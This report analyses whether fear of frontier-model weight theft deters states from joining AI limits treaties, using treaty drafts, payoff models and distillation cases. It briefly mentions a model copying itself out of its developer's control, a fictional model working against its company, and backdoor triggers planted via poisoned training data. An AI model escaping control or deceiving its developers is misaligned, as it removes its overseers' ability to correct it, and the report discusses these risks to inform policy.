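# Fear of Model Theft as an Obstacle to International AI Agreements

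## How stolen AI models could undo an agreement to hold back

A limits agreement is an international agreement to cap or slow the development of more capable AI. None is in force, but researchers have drafted several since 2023, mostly out of concern that AI systems much more powerful than today's could escape human control or help someone cause a catastrophe. The drafts borrow from arms control and face one of its long-standing problems, because a state will hold back only if it trusts that doing so won't leave it worse off. AI complicates this because the most capable models are software, and a country outside the agreement might copy one.

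### What a thief would take

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which pass data through layers of small, connected processing units. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, calls the strength of each connection a weight. During training, a program feeds the network huge amounts of data and adjusts the weights whenever the output is wrong. The skills the model learns this way are stored in the weights, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

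The weights of a frontier model (one of the most capable in existence at a given time) take up little storage. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the top openly published models at around one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Training such a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs, the specialized chips that do most AI computing, but a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the trained model. In ordinary training, developers also keep many copies of the weights on different machines and save intermediate versions. If a government later ordered a developer to delete a model, the developer could not prove that it had deleted every copy.

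The cost of making the file is harder to estimate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs behind its released models. The rest went to things like experiments and synthetic data. At two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs took roughly 23 and 12 percent of the equivalent budget. Spending has grown a great deal since. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

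A thief who copies a model's weights benefits from the experiments behind it as well as the final training run. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes weights as "the end-product of that entire investment". But the thief doesn't get the lab notebooks, and a state that can run a model can't necessarily build the next one.

### What members would give up

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for a coalition led by the US and China. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft mainly restricts the scale of training, prohibiting runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, or arithmetic steps)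 and requiring approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Some existing models exceed the 10^24 limit, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Members could keep using the AI they have but could not train new models on that scale.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that drafts propose training thresholds ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. Their own draft would allow training above its threshold under strict oversight, with a power to pause it if the risk looks unacceptable.

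Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a cap on training slows progress without stopping it, because better data and algorithms get more out of the same amount of computing. Scher and colleagues cite a trend under which the computing needed for a given level of ability falls each year to about a third of what it was. Their proposed treaty would therefore also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or would make the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would enforce the cap by monitoring chips, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site.

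These controls mostly apply to developing models, which a thief does not have to do. Barnett considers it substantially harder to restrict who runs a dangerous model than who trains one, because running one takes so few chips. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, in a post defending the institute's draft, replies in effect that chips still matter because countries without large stocks of them could not operate high-end models at a competitive cost. Both points can be true, since a handful of chips can run a copied model but not at the scale a whole economy or an army would need.

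### The claim in four steps

The states that sign a limits agreement are its members, and the rest are outsiders. A rival reaches parity with the state ahead when its models match the best ones the state ahead has. The claim about theft then goes as follows:

1. The state ahead joins a limits agreement and stops training better models.
2. An outsider steals the weights of its best model.
3. The outsider runs the stolen model, which brings it to parity, and perhaps goes on to improve the model and pull ahead.
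4. The state ahead foresees all this and refuses to join.

The theft never has to happen. If the state ahead thinks it likely enough, and costly enough, the agreement fails before anyone signs it.

The agreement would prolong parity between a member and an outsider that has a copy of its model. In an open race, a stolen model becomes outdated because its owner is already training a better one. A member of the agreement has promised not to do that, so the copy would match the member's best model for as long as the promise holds. Meanwhile, the outsider could keep improving the copy, limited only by its own lack of chips and skill.

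Published work already makes parts of this argument. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists weight theft among the things that would "complicate global coordination", and judges that AI projects fall far short of the security needed to keep out a determined state. *AI Security Priorities* warns that theft could wipe out years of technological advantage and make racing worse. The MIRI Technical Governance Team discusses an objection very close to the argument's last step, namely that countries will not give up a lead if less cautious ones would then overtake them. In that objection, however, the others overtake by continuing to race, not by stealing models.

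Parity could also break an agreement after it had come into force. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties sometimes allows a state to leave a treaty when circumstances have changed fundamentally. Finke thinks a likely example would be an outsider gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the members have. He recommends that a member give four months' notice before it withdraws. He bases that number on the fastest construction of a frontier data center so far, so that members who see an outsider start building have time to stay ahead. This timetable is poorly suited to theft, because an outsider that only wants to run a copied model doesn't need a giant data center, and the members might get no warning.

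### Why confidence matters

Suppose that two states lead in AI, and that each government believes a continued race could end with a system nobody controls. Each would most like both to stop, and would least like to stop alone and be at the mercy of a rival that carried on. If one government is confident that the other has stopped, it stops too, because racing on alone would bring back the danger it fears. If it suspects that the other is still training, it keeps training as well. Either outcome can last, and which one the two states settle into depends on what each believes about the other. This is an assurance problem, which some authors call a trust dilemma or a stag hunt.

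If each government instead most wants to race while the other stands still, but still prefers both stopping to both racing, they face a prisoner's dilemma. Each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, and both get an outcome they like less than joint restraint. Proof that the rival has stopped doesn't help, and if anything makes racing more tempting. Only penalties or rewards large enough to change what each side wants could hold such an agreement together.

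Researchers disagree about whether a state would want to race to build advanced AI even if it expected its rivals to hold back. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, assuming that a state cares about its capability relative to its rival's, so pausing alone always leaves it worse off. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race for superintelligence would endanger even the winner, through war or loss of control, and that a state that understood this would want to race only if it expected others to. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) reaches the same conclusion. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, include both possibilities in a single model, where the result depends largely on how bad a government thinks an uncontrolled AI would be compared with what it could gain by getting there first.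 This seems the right way to frame the disagreement, because the two camps differ mainly over how dangerous they think the race is, or how dangerous they expect governments to find it.

In a prisoner's dilemma, the state that is ahead refuses to stop whether or not it fears theft, so that fear can't change its decision. The four-step claim can explain a refusal only if the state would otherwise have been willing to join, so it presupposes an assurance problem or something close to one.

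Katzke and Futerman argue that a state will hold back as long as it puts the chance of the other's cooperation above some critical level. The worse the race looks compared with joint restraint, the lower that level is. But their argument is about confidence in the other side's choices. Two states could both keep their word and still lose a model to an outside thief, so each would have to be confident in the other's computer security as well as its honesty.

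### Three other fears

**Outsiders may catch up through their own work.** Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years. Finke assumes a US lead of around seven months over China. These figures set a rough limit on how much time theft saves, since a thief that was seven months behind and still advancing saves seven months. The MIRI draft tries to slow outsiders' own work by denying them chips and chipmaking equipment and by forbidding people in member states to help them, while theft calls for better protection of the weights.

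Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs, which copies some of that model's abilities without copying its weights. Newspapers may well call this stealing a model, but securing the weights does not prevent it, because the copier needs only the outputs. In a joint cybersecurity advisory of September 2026, three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accuse DeepSeek, Alibaba and four other Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale since at least late 2024. The agencies say the companies sent millions of requests through commercial interfaces, cloud providers and gray-market proxies.

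A government could sign an agreement and then train a forbidden model in secret. Verification is how members check that others are keeping the terms. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on evading these checks. Scher and colleagues expect China and the United States each to assume that the other is hiding chips. Even flawless verification would not reduce the risk of theft by outsiders, because it shows what members are doing with their own chips and reveals little about an outsider's spies. The fears of cheating and theft sometimes overlap. For example, a member might secretly move banned research to a country that never signed, a possibility the MIRI Technical Governance Team also raises.

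**Inspection may expose secrets.** Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring must reveal enough to prove compliance without threatening the inspected state's security, and often no arrangement does both. Scher and colleagues admit that verification under their own draft risks leaking sensitive information. At first it would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips. The fear of exposing secrets can then become a fear of theft, because an inspector beside the machines that hold the weights is better placed to copy them than most hackers abroad. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* also raises the question of whether tight security might do harm by making AI projects less visible to other countries. Katzke and Futerman are fairly relaxed about exposure in the case of superintelligence,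 because they expect that a state could keep its military computing away from inspected sites and would accept some leakage to avoid a race it considered disastrous.

### A good reason and the actual reason

The four-step claim contains two assertions. The first is that theft gives a state good reason to refuse an agreement. Testing this requires knowing how likely theft is, what a stolen model is worth to the thief, and how the state would fare outside the agreement, where its models could still be stolen. The second is that theft is the reason states actually refuse. Game theory cannot establish this, which requires evidence of what governments say and do in response to proposed limits.

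A government might have good reason to fear model theft but never consider it, or it might cite theft to justify a refusal it had already decided on for commercial reasons. Scher and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the lack of a deal in mid-2025, which is that neither the United States nor China was worried enough about superintelligence to want a halt. If so, better security for model weights would not have led either country to negotiate.

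## What a state gains by stealing a frontier model

A state that steals a frontier model gets its abilities without the expert team or the months of research needed to build it, as Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. Helen Toner heads the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University and is a former OpenAI board member. How much power the state gains from the model is harder to say, because it depends on the state's chips and researchers and on what the victim does next.

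### What comes with the file

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as help with biological weapons, and monitor how customers use them. A state that steals a model can run it on its own machines, where the developer can't see it, and train it to stop refusing. The research organization RAND wrote in a 2024 study on protecting model weights that whoever takes them gains a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". The state can also retrain the model for purposes such as surveillance or military planning.

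Toner estimates that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes it awkward but not impossible to steal unnoticed. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that compressing the file could make it much faster to steal.

Banerjee writes in an informal blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, that a stolen weights file reveals the architecture (how the network's layers fit together) but not much else. The thief still lacks the training data, the order of the training steps and the practical knowledge of the staff.

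A capable thief may also get some of the developer's training secrets and practical experience. Toner notes that a valuable training secret can be as short as one sentence in an internal message, and that researchers carry such secrets with them when they change jobs. Banerjee thinks that anyone able to reach the weights has probably taken many of the secrets too. If the developer had trained the model on its internal documents, the thief could also get secrets by asking the model. Practical experience used to be the hardest thing to steal. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress on China, Lohn (2026) warns that this is changing because companies that hand work to AI agents have to write down what their engineers know, and hackers can then copy it.

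Nobody can copy chips over a network, however. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that found the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 percent. China's own factories won't close the gap soon. *2028* (2026), a policy paper from Claude's developer, Anthropic, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027. Anthropic has a stake in the argument because it campaigns for tighter controls on chip exports, but Chinese AI executives also complain about the shortage.

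A state short of chips could use a stolen model for hacking more easily than for selling access or training a successor. Banerjee doubts that a state like Russia could make money by selling access, because it couldn't match OpenAI's prices. Training a successor would also take a great many chips, far more than hacking does. Lohn describes a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models, each with its own job, and used them against real targets. A state with one modest data center could do the same with a stolen model that was better than any it had before.

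Banerjee also suggests that a thief might sell the weights to another state, perhaps for more than $100 million, but suspects that few buyers would pay so much while free models are only a few months behind. Activists might publish the weights on principle, but a state probably wouldn't, because publication would reveal the theft and cause a diplomatic row. The model might also copy itself out of its developer's control, but no state would gain from that. Banerjee sees more value in stealing an unreleased model, particularly one that speeds up AI research.

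### Why a limit changes the value of a copy

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many test results into one score for each model. Epoch AI found that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. For comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are about 8 points apart.

That pace gives a rough measure of how much more slowly a stolen copy would become outdated under a limits agreement. The table shows where a state that stole the world's best model today would stand after one year. The last column assumes that the state improves the copy at half the recent pace.

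| What the victim does | Thief leaves the copy unchanged | Thief improves it by 7 points |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps racing (gains 14 points) | 14 points behind | 7 points behind |
| Slows down (gains 7 points) | 7 points behind | Level |
| Stops (gains nothing) | Level | 7 points ahead |

The middle row matters because many proposed agreements would slow AI progress without ending it. Under such an agreement, a stolen model would still become outdated, but more slowly.

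The table overstates what theft adds because it leaves out what the outsider could have done without stealing. Suppose an outsider's own models are seven months behind and improve as fast as the frontier used to. Even without theft, it catches up seven months after the members stop, then overtakes them. From then on its own models are as good as the copy, so an earlier theft makes little difference unless the outsider has learned something from the copy or used it to speed up its research.

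An outsider may barely be able to advance on its own, perhaps because the members have cut off its supply of chips. It would then stay behind for as long as the agreement lasts, unless theft let it catch up and stay level. Theft therefore does the most damage to an agreement that is otherwise working. The members have a bigger problem than theft if they can't slow outsiders down.

### When the stolen model does research

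A stolen model might help the thief build a better one. Banerjee imagines a future in which OpenAI has an unreleased model that makes AI research five times as fast. A lagging country that stole it could in theory do a year's research in about ten weeks, and Banerjee thinks the theft would make leaping ahead far easier.

The real gain would be smaller. Finding better training methods takes experiments, and experiments take chips. Anthropic's policy paper argues that a lead in computing power therefore turns into a lead in algorithms, which would leave a thief with few chips waiting for its experiments to finish. The thief may also already have a model that can assist with research, in which case it gains only the stolen model's advantage over its own. The Chinese developer MiniMax says that its M2.7 model helped with its own training, according to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report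 from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank.

An agreement could make even a modest speed-up from a stolen model matter, because only the thief would get it. In an open race, the victim also uses the model to speed up its own research. Under an agreement like MIRI's draft treaty, members would have to stop such research, but a state outside the agreement would still be free to use the stolen model for it.

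A few months' advantage could be worth far more if models begin to do most of the work of improving models, because a state that reaches that point six months early might use the time to extend its lead. How far it could go with limited chips is unknown.

### Whether China wants parity

The four-step claim assumes that an outsider would want to match the best American models. China would be the obvious outsider to any agreement it hadn't joined, but Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at CSET, warns Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on the frontier. He thinks US companies are racing to build the most capable systems and put that goal ahead of almost everything else, while China is trying to reach as many users as possible with free models that are good enough.

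Lohn points out that China blocks American AI services, even as the American companies refuse to serve China. The United States loosened its controls on some AI chips in late 2025, but by April 2026 China had bought none of them. Lohn suggests that the Chinese government would rather put up with shortages than depend on a supplier that could cut it off.

Chinese officials also have reason to distrust a foreign model. Its developer's political views may have shaped its answers, and someone may have hidden a trigger in it that changes its behavior. Lohn cites research showing that an attacker can plant such a trigger with as few as 250 documents in the training data. A state that stole a model would have to worry about hidden triggers before connecting it to military networks.

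Lohn still thinks the motive to steal is growing. The best models now give an advantage in hacking, and Anthropic's Mythos, which was especially good at finding software flaws, was not on general sale when he testified. If China wanted to know what Mythos could do, he said, it would have to steal it. Chinese companies have also smuggled in billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, which suggests that they want American technology.

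Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees less ambivalence. In a July 2026 post for the company, he said China wants to overtake the US at the frontier, and that his main fear was a powerful model trained in secret for its army and security services. The two views can be reconciled, since a government could encourage cheap models for the market and still want the best available one for its spies.

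### Catching up without stealing weights

An outsider has other ways to catch up, and a theft is worth only what it adds to them.

American companies complain most about **distillation**. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. They mainly targeted Claude's skill at reasoning, coding and using software tools. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses, payment methods and other records, in some cases to particular employees. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

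Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reported that the three US agencies behind the September advisory also said the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation. China rejects the charge. Its embassy called an earlier White House version of it "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that China has also threatened countermeasures if the US tries to constrain Chinese models.

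Distillation is a normal technique that companies often use to make smaller versions of their own models. An industry letter of July 2026, which Willison quotes on his blog, asks policymakers not to confuse legitimate distillation with misappropriation. OpenAI and Google both signed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), although both have reported distillation campaigns against their own models. They object to them because the campaigns used fake accounts and broke terms of service.

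There is much better evidence that these campaigns took place than of how much they helped. CNAS cites an estimate that the exchanges Anthropic found totaled 150 to 400 billion tokens (small chunks of text). It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens that DeepSeek is thought to have used for one stage of training its R1 model, and says that even a third of the total would be vastly more. But DeepSeek, one of the three companies involved, had only about 1 percent of the exchanges, or roughly 1 to 4 billion tokens if those exchanges were of average length. Anthropic may have missed other exchanges.

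CNAS argues that companies in such a competitive market wouldn't go to the trouble of distillation for nothing. That seems right, but it doesn't show how large the benefit is. To measure that, a researcher would have to train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, and no outsider has the materials. Toner thinks distillation is unlikely to be the main reason Chinese developers keep up. According to CyberScoop, the American agencies disagree and treat it as a critical part of China's industrial policy on AI.

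However much a state gains from distillation, it would gain more from theft. Amodei thinks distillation can bring China to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. Distillation also requires access to the victim's model, so it doesn't work on a model that the developer keeps to itself.

A thief with the weights could also distill the model, and the developer could not stop it by closing accounts. It could generate as much training data as its chips allowed and read the step-by-step reasoning that many developers hide from customers. But it would have to pay for the computing, whereas someone distilling through accounts gets answers from American data centers.

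**Openly released weights** give an outsider nearly everything a theft would. Anyone can download such a model, run it privately, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer can never take it back. The only drawback is that it is slightly weaker than the best closed models. According to Epoch AI, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch's index, between January and late May 2026. At 14 points a year, the frontier would take about seven months to gain 8 points, so the four-month gap suggests that it was moving unusually fast in early 2026. If so, a stolen copy would also have fallen behind faster than assumed in the table.

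The third option is for a state to do its own research, and China is far better placed to do this than any other likely outsider. Toner calls China's AI scientists innovative and says it would be a mistake to attribute their progress to theft alone. Most other countries have no comparable talent, so their realistic alternative to a stolen model is a free Chinese one.

### How much is left to gain

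Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026, Lohn estimated it at about half a year. The gap may have narrowed since. On July 16, Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open model that ranked third on the testing company Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reviews Moonshot's own tests, in which Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of 35 benchmarks. Moonshot chose the comparison, and Fable 5 still matched or beat Kimi K3 on the other 23.

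Stanford's 2026 AI Index found a difference of only 2.7 percent between the top American and Chinese models, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's estimate, because a small difference in test scores can still take months to make up. Months are the more useful unit for valuing a theft because they measure how long the thief would otherwise have to wait.

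On these figures, stealing a released American model would save China between four and seven months. That is a modest gain for an operation that could cause a diplomatic crisis, especially if China mainly wants cheap, widely used models. The gain is larger if those months include a breakthrough in hacking or automated research.

The public figures also cover only models that outsiders can test. American developers keep some of their strongest models to themselves or a few partners for a while, and a thief could take one of those. The time saved would then be the published gap plus the unreleased model's lead over released ones. Outsiders can't measure that lead, so four to seven months is better read as a minimum for a theft of the best model in existence.

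The gap could also grow. Anthropic wants the US to tighten chip controls and stop distillation so that democracies can secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. If that worked, stealing a frontier model would save China one or two years. Every measure that restricts a rival's other ways of catching up, including the chip restrictions in a limits agreement, makes the weights more attractive to steal.

### What thieves have actually taken

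No government or AI company appears to have publicly confirmed that a state has stolen a frontier model's weights. The known cases involve other kinds of secrets. Toner gave the Senate three examples in April 2026:

- In 2023, an attacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging and took information about how the company develops its technology.
- Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, copied large amounts of confidential material while working at Google in 2022 and 2023, much of it about the company's AI chips. In January 2026 he became the first person convicted of AI-related charges under the US Economic Espionage Act.
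- In spring 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers.

These thefts could help a rival train its own models, but none gave it a finished one. According to RAND's 2024 study, the weights of at least one of the top models at the time had leaked irreversibly, but a leak doesn't show that a state can break into a well-guarded company and steal a model's weights.

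A bill in Congress called the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act targets distillation, which is different from the theft described in the four-step claim. No theft of that kind is publicly known, but anyone who counts distillation campaigns as model theft will conclude that it has already happened many times.

But the record would probably look much the same if one or two thefts had succeeded. A thief has good reason to keep quiet, because exposure would bring diplomatic trouble and lead every developer to tighten its security. Banerjee points out that a developer could recognize its own model if the thief published it or sold access to it. The developer would not have that chance if a state used the model only inside its intelligence services.

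## When the risk of theft makes joining the worse choice

A stolen model stays valuable for longer if its owner has agreed to stop improving it. That alone doesn't make refusing to join the better choice, because a state that refuses can also have its models stolen, and it faces the dangers of a race as well. The risk of theft should change the decision only if it makes joining worse for the state than racing.

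### The case for racing

The argument that weak security makes restraint too dangerous became well known in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI systems to take over AI research within a few years and then improve so fast that a lead of a few months could be militarily decisive. In one essay, *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that stealing GPT-4 wouldn't help China much without the recipe behind it, but he worried about the theft of a later model that could do AI research by itself. China could use that model to catch up even from far behind, and the United States would then have to race as fast as it could.

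Aschenbrenner valued a lead partly because it allows time for safety work. A country can spend six months checking that it can control its systems if it is two years ahead, but not if it is two months ahead. He warned that if American developers reached this point with poor security, they would have to either press on and let China steal their models, or wait for better security and risk losing the lead.

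Aschenbrenner objected to treaties for a different reason. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he called the hope for a safety treaty "fanciful" because a country could too easily gain a decisive advantage through a secret crash program. He contrasted this with nuclear arms control in the 1980s. The United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated or a new nuclear power could not overpower them by building some more. He would offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win.

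Together, these two arguments come close to the four-step claim. An outsider that had stolen a frontier model would begin its crash program level with the members. But Aschenbrenner's answer to theft was better security, and he didn't think speed could replace it. He wanted developers to accept security measures that slowed them by 10 percent, because working at 90 percent speed would still give their country an advantage, while having everything stolen would leave it with none. This is a problem for anyone who cites poor security as a reason to race, because a racing state with poor security also loses its lead to theft.

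*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) depicts similar fears in a fictional scenario. China is about six months behind when its spies start planning to steal the weights of the best American model. They succeed in February 2027. China has far less computing power, and by August its research is moving at only half the American pace, but it is still just two months behind. When the leading American company finds signs that its newest model is working against it, its managers are reluctant to stop using the model, partly because a pause could let China take the lead.

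*AI 2027* also includes a refused treaty, but theft isn't the reason. In one of its two endings, China is losing and frightened, and it offers major concessions in return for a pause. The company's leaders argue against pausing, asking the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" In the other ending, the United States slows down without a treaty and protects its lead by giving the company most of its American competitors' computing power. The scenario shows how some well-informed people imagined the choice in 2025, which is weak evidence of how a government would make it.

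The writers have since pushed back their forecasts. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the leading company has two American competitors that are each only a month behind. That makes theft easier, because a spy can target whichever of the three has the worst security and still get a model at most a month behind the leader's.

Some people still see a lead as a safety margin. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes extending the American lead over China to buy time for managing risks. But the same package, as published by the think tank IFP, also recommends security guidelines for model weights and joint work with China to prepare verification measures. Its supporters evidently think a country can try to widen its lead and still keep an agreement possible.

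### Comparing the two choices

The model below is this report's illustration, with assumed numbers. The leading state must choose between racing and joining an agreement to limit AI. It values keeping its lead at 1, parity with an outsider at 0.4 and a catastrophe at 0. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if it races and 2 percent if it joins.

The 10 percent figure has some precedent in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), which uses it for an uncontrolled race. Aarne and Petrie base it partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median answer put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5 percent or more. The 2 percent figure is a guess. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rates the risk of losing control of AI as low under a coordinated halt and high under an American project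 to win the race, but doesn't convert those ratings into probabilities.

Let x_R be the chance that an outsider reaches parity if the state races, and x_L the chance if it joins. Parity costs the state 0.6, the difference between 1 and 0.4. If there is no catastrophe, racing is therefore worth 1 − 0.6x_R on average, and joining is worth 1 − 0.6x_L. Multiplying each by the chance of avoiding catastrophe shows that joining is better when:

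0.98 × (1 − 0.6x_L) > 0.90 × (1 − 0.6x_R)

The table applies this condition to three states, from one that would probably keep its lead in a race to one that would probably lose it.

| Chance of parity if the state races (x_R) | Value of racing | State joins only if x_L is below | Extra risk of parity it will accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

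A state with a secure lead has the most to lose by joining. If an agreement raised its risk of parity from 5 to 20 percent, it would do better to refuse. Few states could be confident that their risk without an agreement was as low as 5 percent. Aschenbrenner cites a security expert who thought that if China made theft a top priority, developers would need something like a government project to reduce the chance of theft to single digits.

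A state that expects to lose its lead anyway should join unless parity under the agreement is almost certain. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, makes a related argument against scrapping safety rules to win the race. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, and Abiri sees no sense in giving up lasting safety for an advantage that disappears so quickly. The reasoning holds even if the gap closed without any theft, because a lead that is about to vanish is a poor reason to accept the dangers of a race.

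When x_L and x_R are equal, joining is always better in this model, however high they are. Poor security is therefore no reason to refuse if the state would be just as likely to lose its lead by racing. The relevant risk is the extra chance of losing the lead that joining brings.

### How security changes the decision

Joining can raise the chance of parity even if it doesn't make theft more likely, because a stolen copy goes out of date more slowly under a limit. Suppose thieves have a 50 percent chance of success either way, and a successful theft leads to parity 20 percent of the time if the owner keeps racing and 80 percent of the time if the owner has stopped. The chance of parity is 10 percent in a race and 40 percent under the agreement. The state should refuse to join, because it could accept at most a 23 percent chance of parity.

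Suppose that better security cuts the chance of theft to 20 percent in both cases. The chance of parity falls to 4 percent in a race and 16 percent under the agreement, and joining becomes slightly better than refusing. With these numbers, joining is the better choice when the chance of theft is below about 22 percent. The fear of theft can therefore be a good reason to refuse an agreement, and general improvements in security can remove that reason.

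Security that protects a state only while it is racing makes joining less attractive. If the chance of parity is 30 percent with or without the agreement, the state joins. If new defenses then cut the chance to 5 percent in a race but leave it at 30 percent under the agreement, the state refuses, although it is safer than before. Defenses that only delay a thief could have this effect, because a year's delay leaves the thief with an outdated model only if the owner is still racing.

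The model so far includes parity only as a loss of power for the leading state, with no effect on the risk of catastrophe. But a thief that starts racing by itself with the stolen model brings back some of the danger the agreement was meant to remove. Suppose the chance of catastrophe under the agreement is therefore 0.02 + 0.08x_L, which rises to the full 10 percent if parity is certain. The threshold then falls from 0.41 to about 0.37 in the middle row of the table and from 0.18 to 0.16 in the top row. These changes are small, and joining is still better if the chance of parity is below 100 percent and the same whether or not the state joins.

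The assumed danger of racing makes a bigger difference. If racing carried a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the original middle threshold would rise from 0.41 to 0.55. A government that thought racing no more dangerous than joining would refuse any agreement that raised its risk of parity. Two governments with equally good security could therefore reach opposite decisions because they disagreed about how dangerous racing is.

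Aarne and Petrie derive a comparable condition differently. They propose tamper-resistant hardware that would let countries verify how others use their AI chips, and ask when two rival powers would keep an agreement based on it. They set the value of the agreement at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. The expected value of defecting is then the value of winning, multiplied by the chance of avoiding catastrophe and by the state's chance of winning after it defects. A state keeps the agreement if this is less than 1. If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent, the state defects only if it has at least a 74 percent chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56 percent.

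They apply the same test to a state deciding whether to join, and conclude that one with an 80 percent chance of winning the race might still join. But with the numbers in their main example, racing is worth 1.08 to that state, so it would join only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 17 percent.

Aarne and Petrie's calculation leaves out theft by outsiders. If the risk of theft cut the value of the agreement from 1 to 0.8, the 74 percent threshold would fall to 59 percent, and more states would prefer to race. Theft during a race would make racing less attractive by lowering the chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that the lagging state could offer concessions to persuade a reluctant leading state to join. In principle, these concessions could compensate the leading state for the risk of theft.

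### When two states must trust each other

The comparison between racing and joining assumed that the other members would keep their word. Suppose instead that an agreement needs two members and neither is sure what the other will do. The table shows one state's payoffs, again with assumed numbers. The other state's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | Other state limits | Other state races |
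|---|---|---|
| **This state limits** | 4 | 0 |
| **This state races** | 3 | 2 |

*Against racing to AGI* ranks the four outcomes in the same order, which makes this an assurance problem.

Let p be the probability that the other state limits. Limiting is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so limiting is better when p is above 2/3. If both governments put p at 1/2, both will race, although each would get 4 instead of 2 if both limited. Game theorists call the better outcome "risk dominated". *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) illustrates this problem with a similar game.

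Promises may not give each state the confidence it needs. Even a state that plans to race has a reason to promise restraint, because it gets 3 if the other state limits and only 2 if the other doesn't.

Theft by outsiders makes joint restraint less valuable. If it reduces that value by t for each member, from 4 to 4 − t, a state should limit only if p is above 2/(3 − t). At t = 0.5, the confidence it needs rises from 67 to 80 percent. At t = 1, no amount of confidence is enough, because joint restraint is worth no more than racing alone. The reduction t covers only the extra harm theft does under joint restraint. If theft lowered the value of every outcome by the same amount, the threshold would stay at 2/3.

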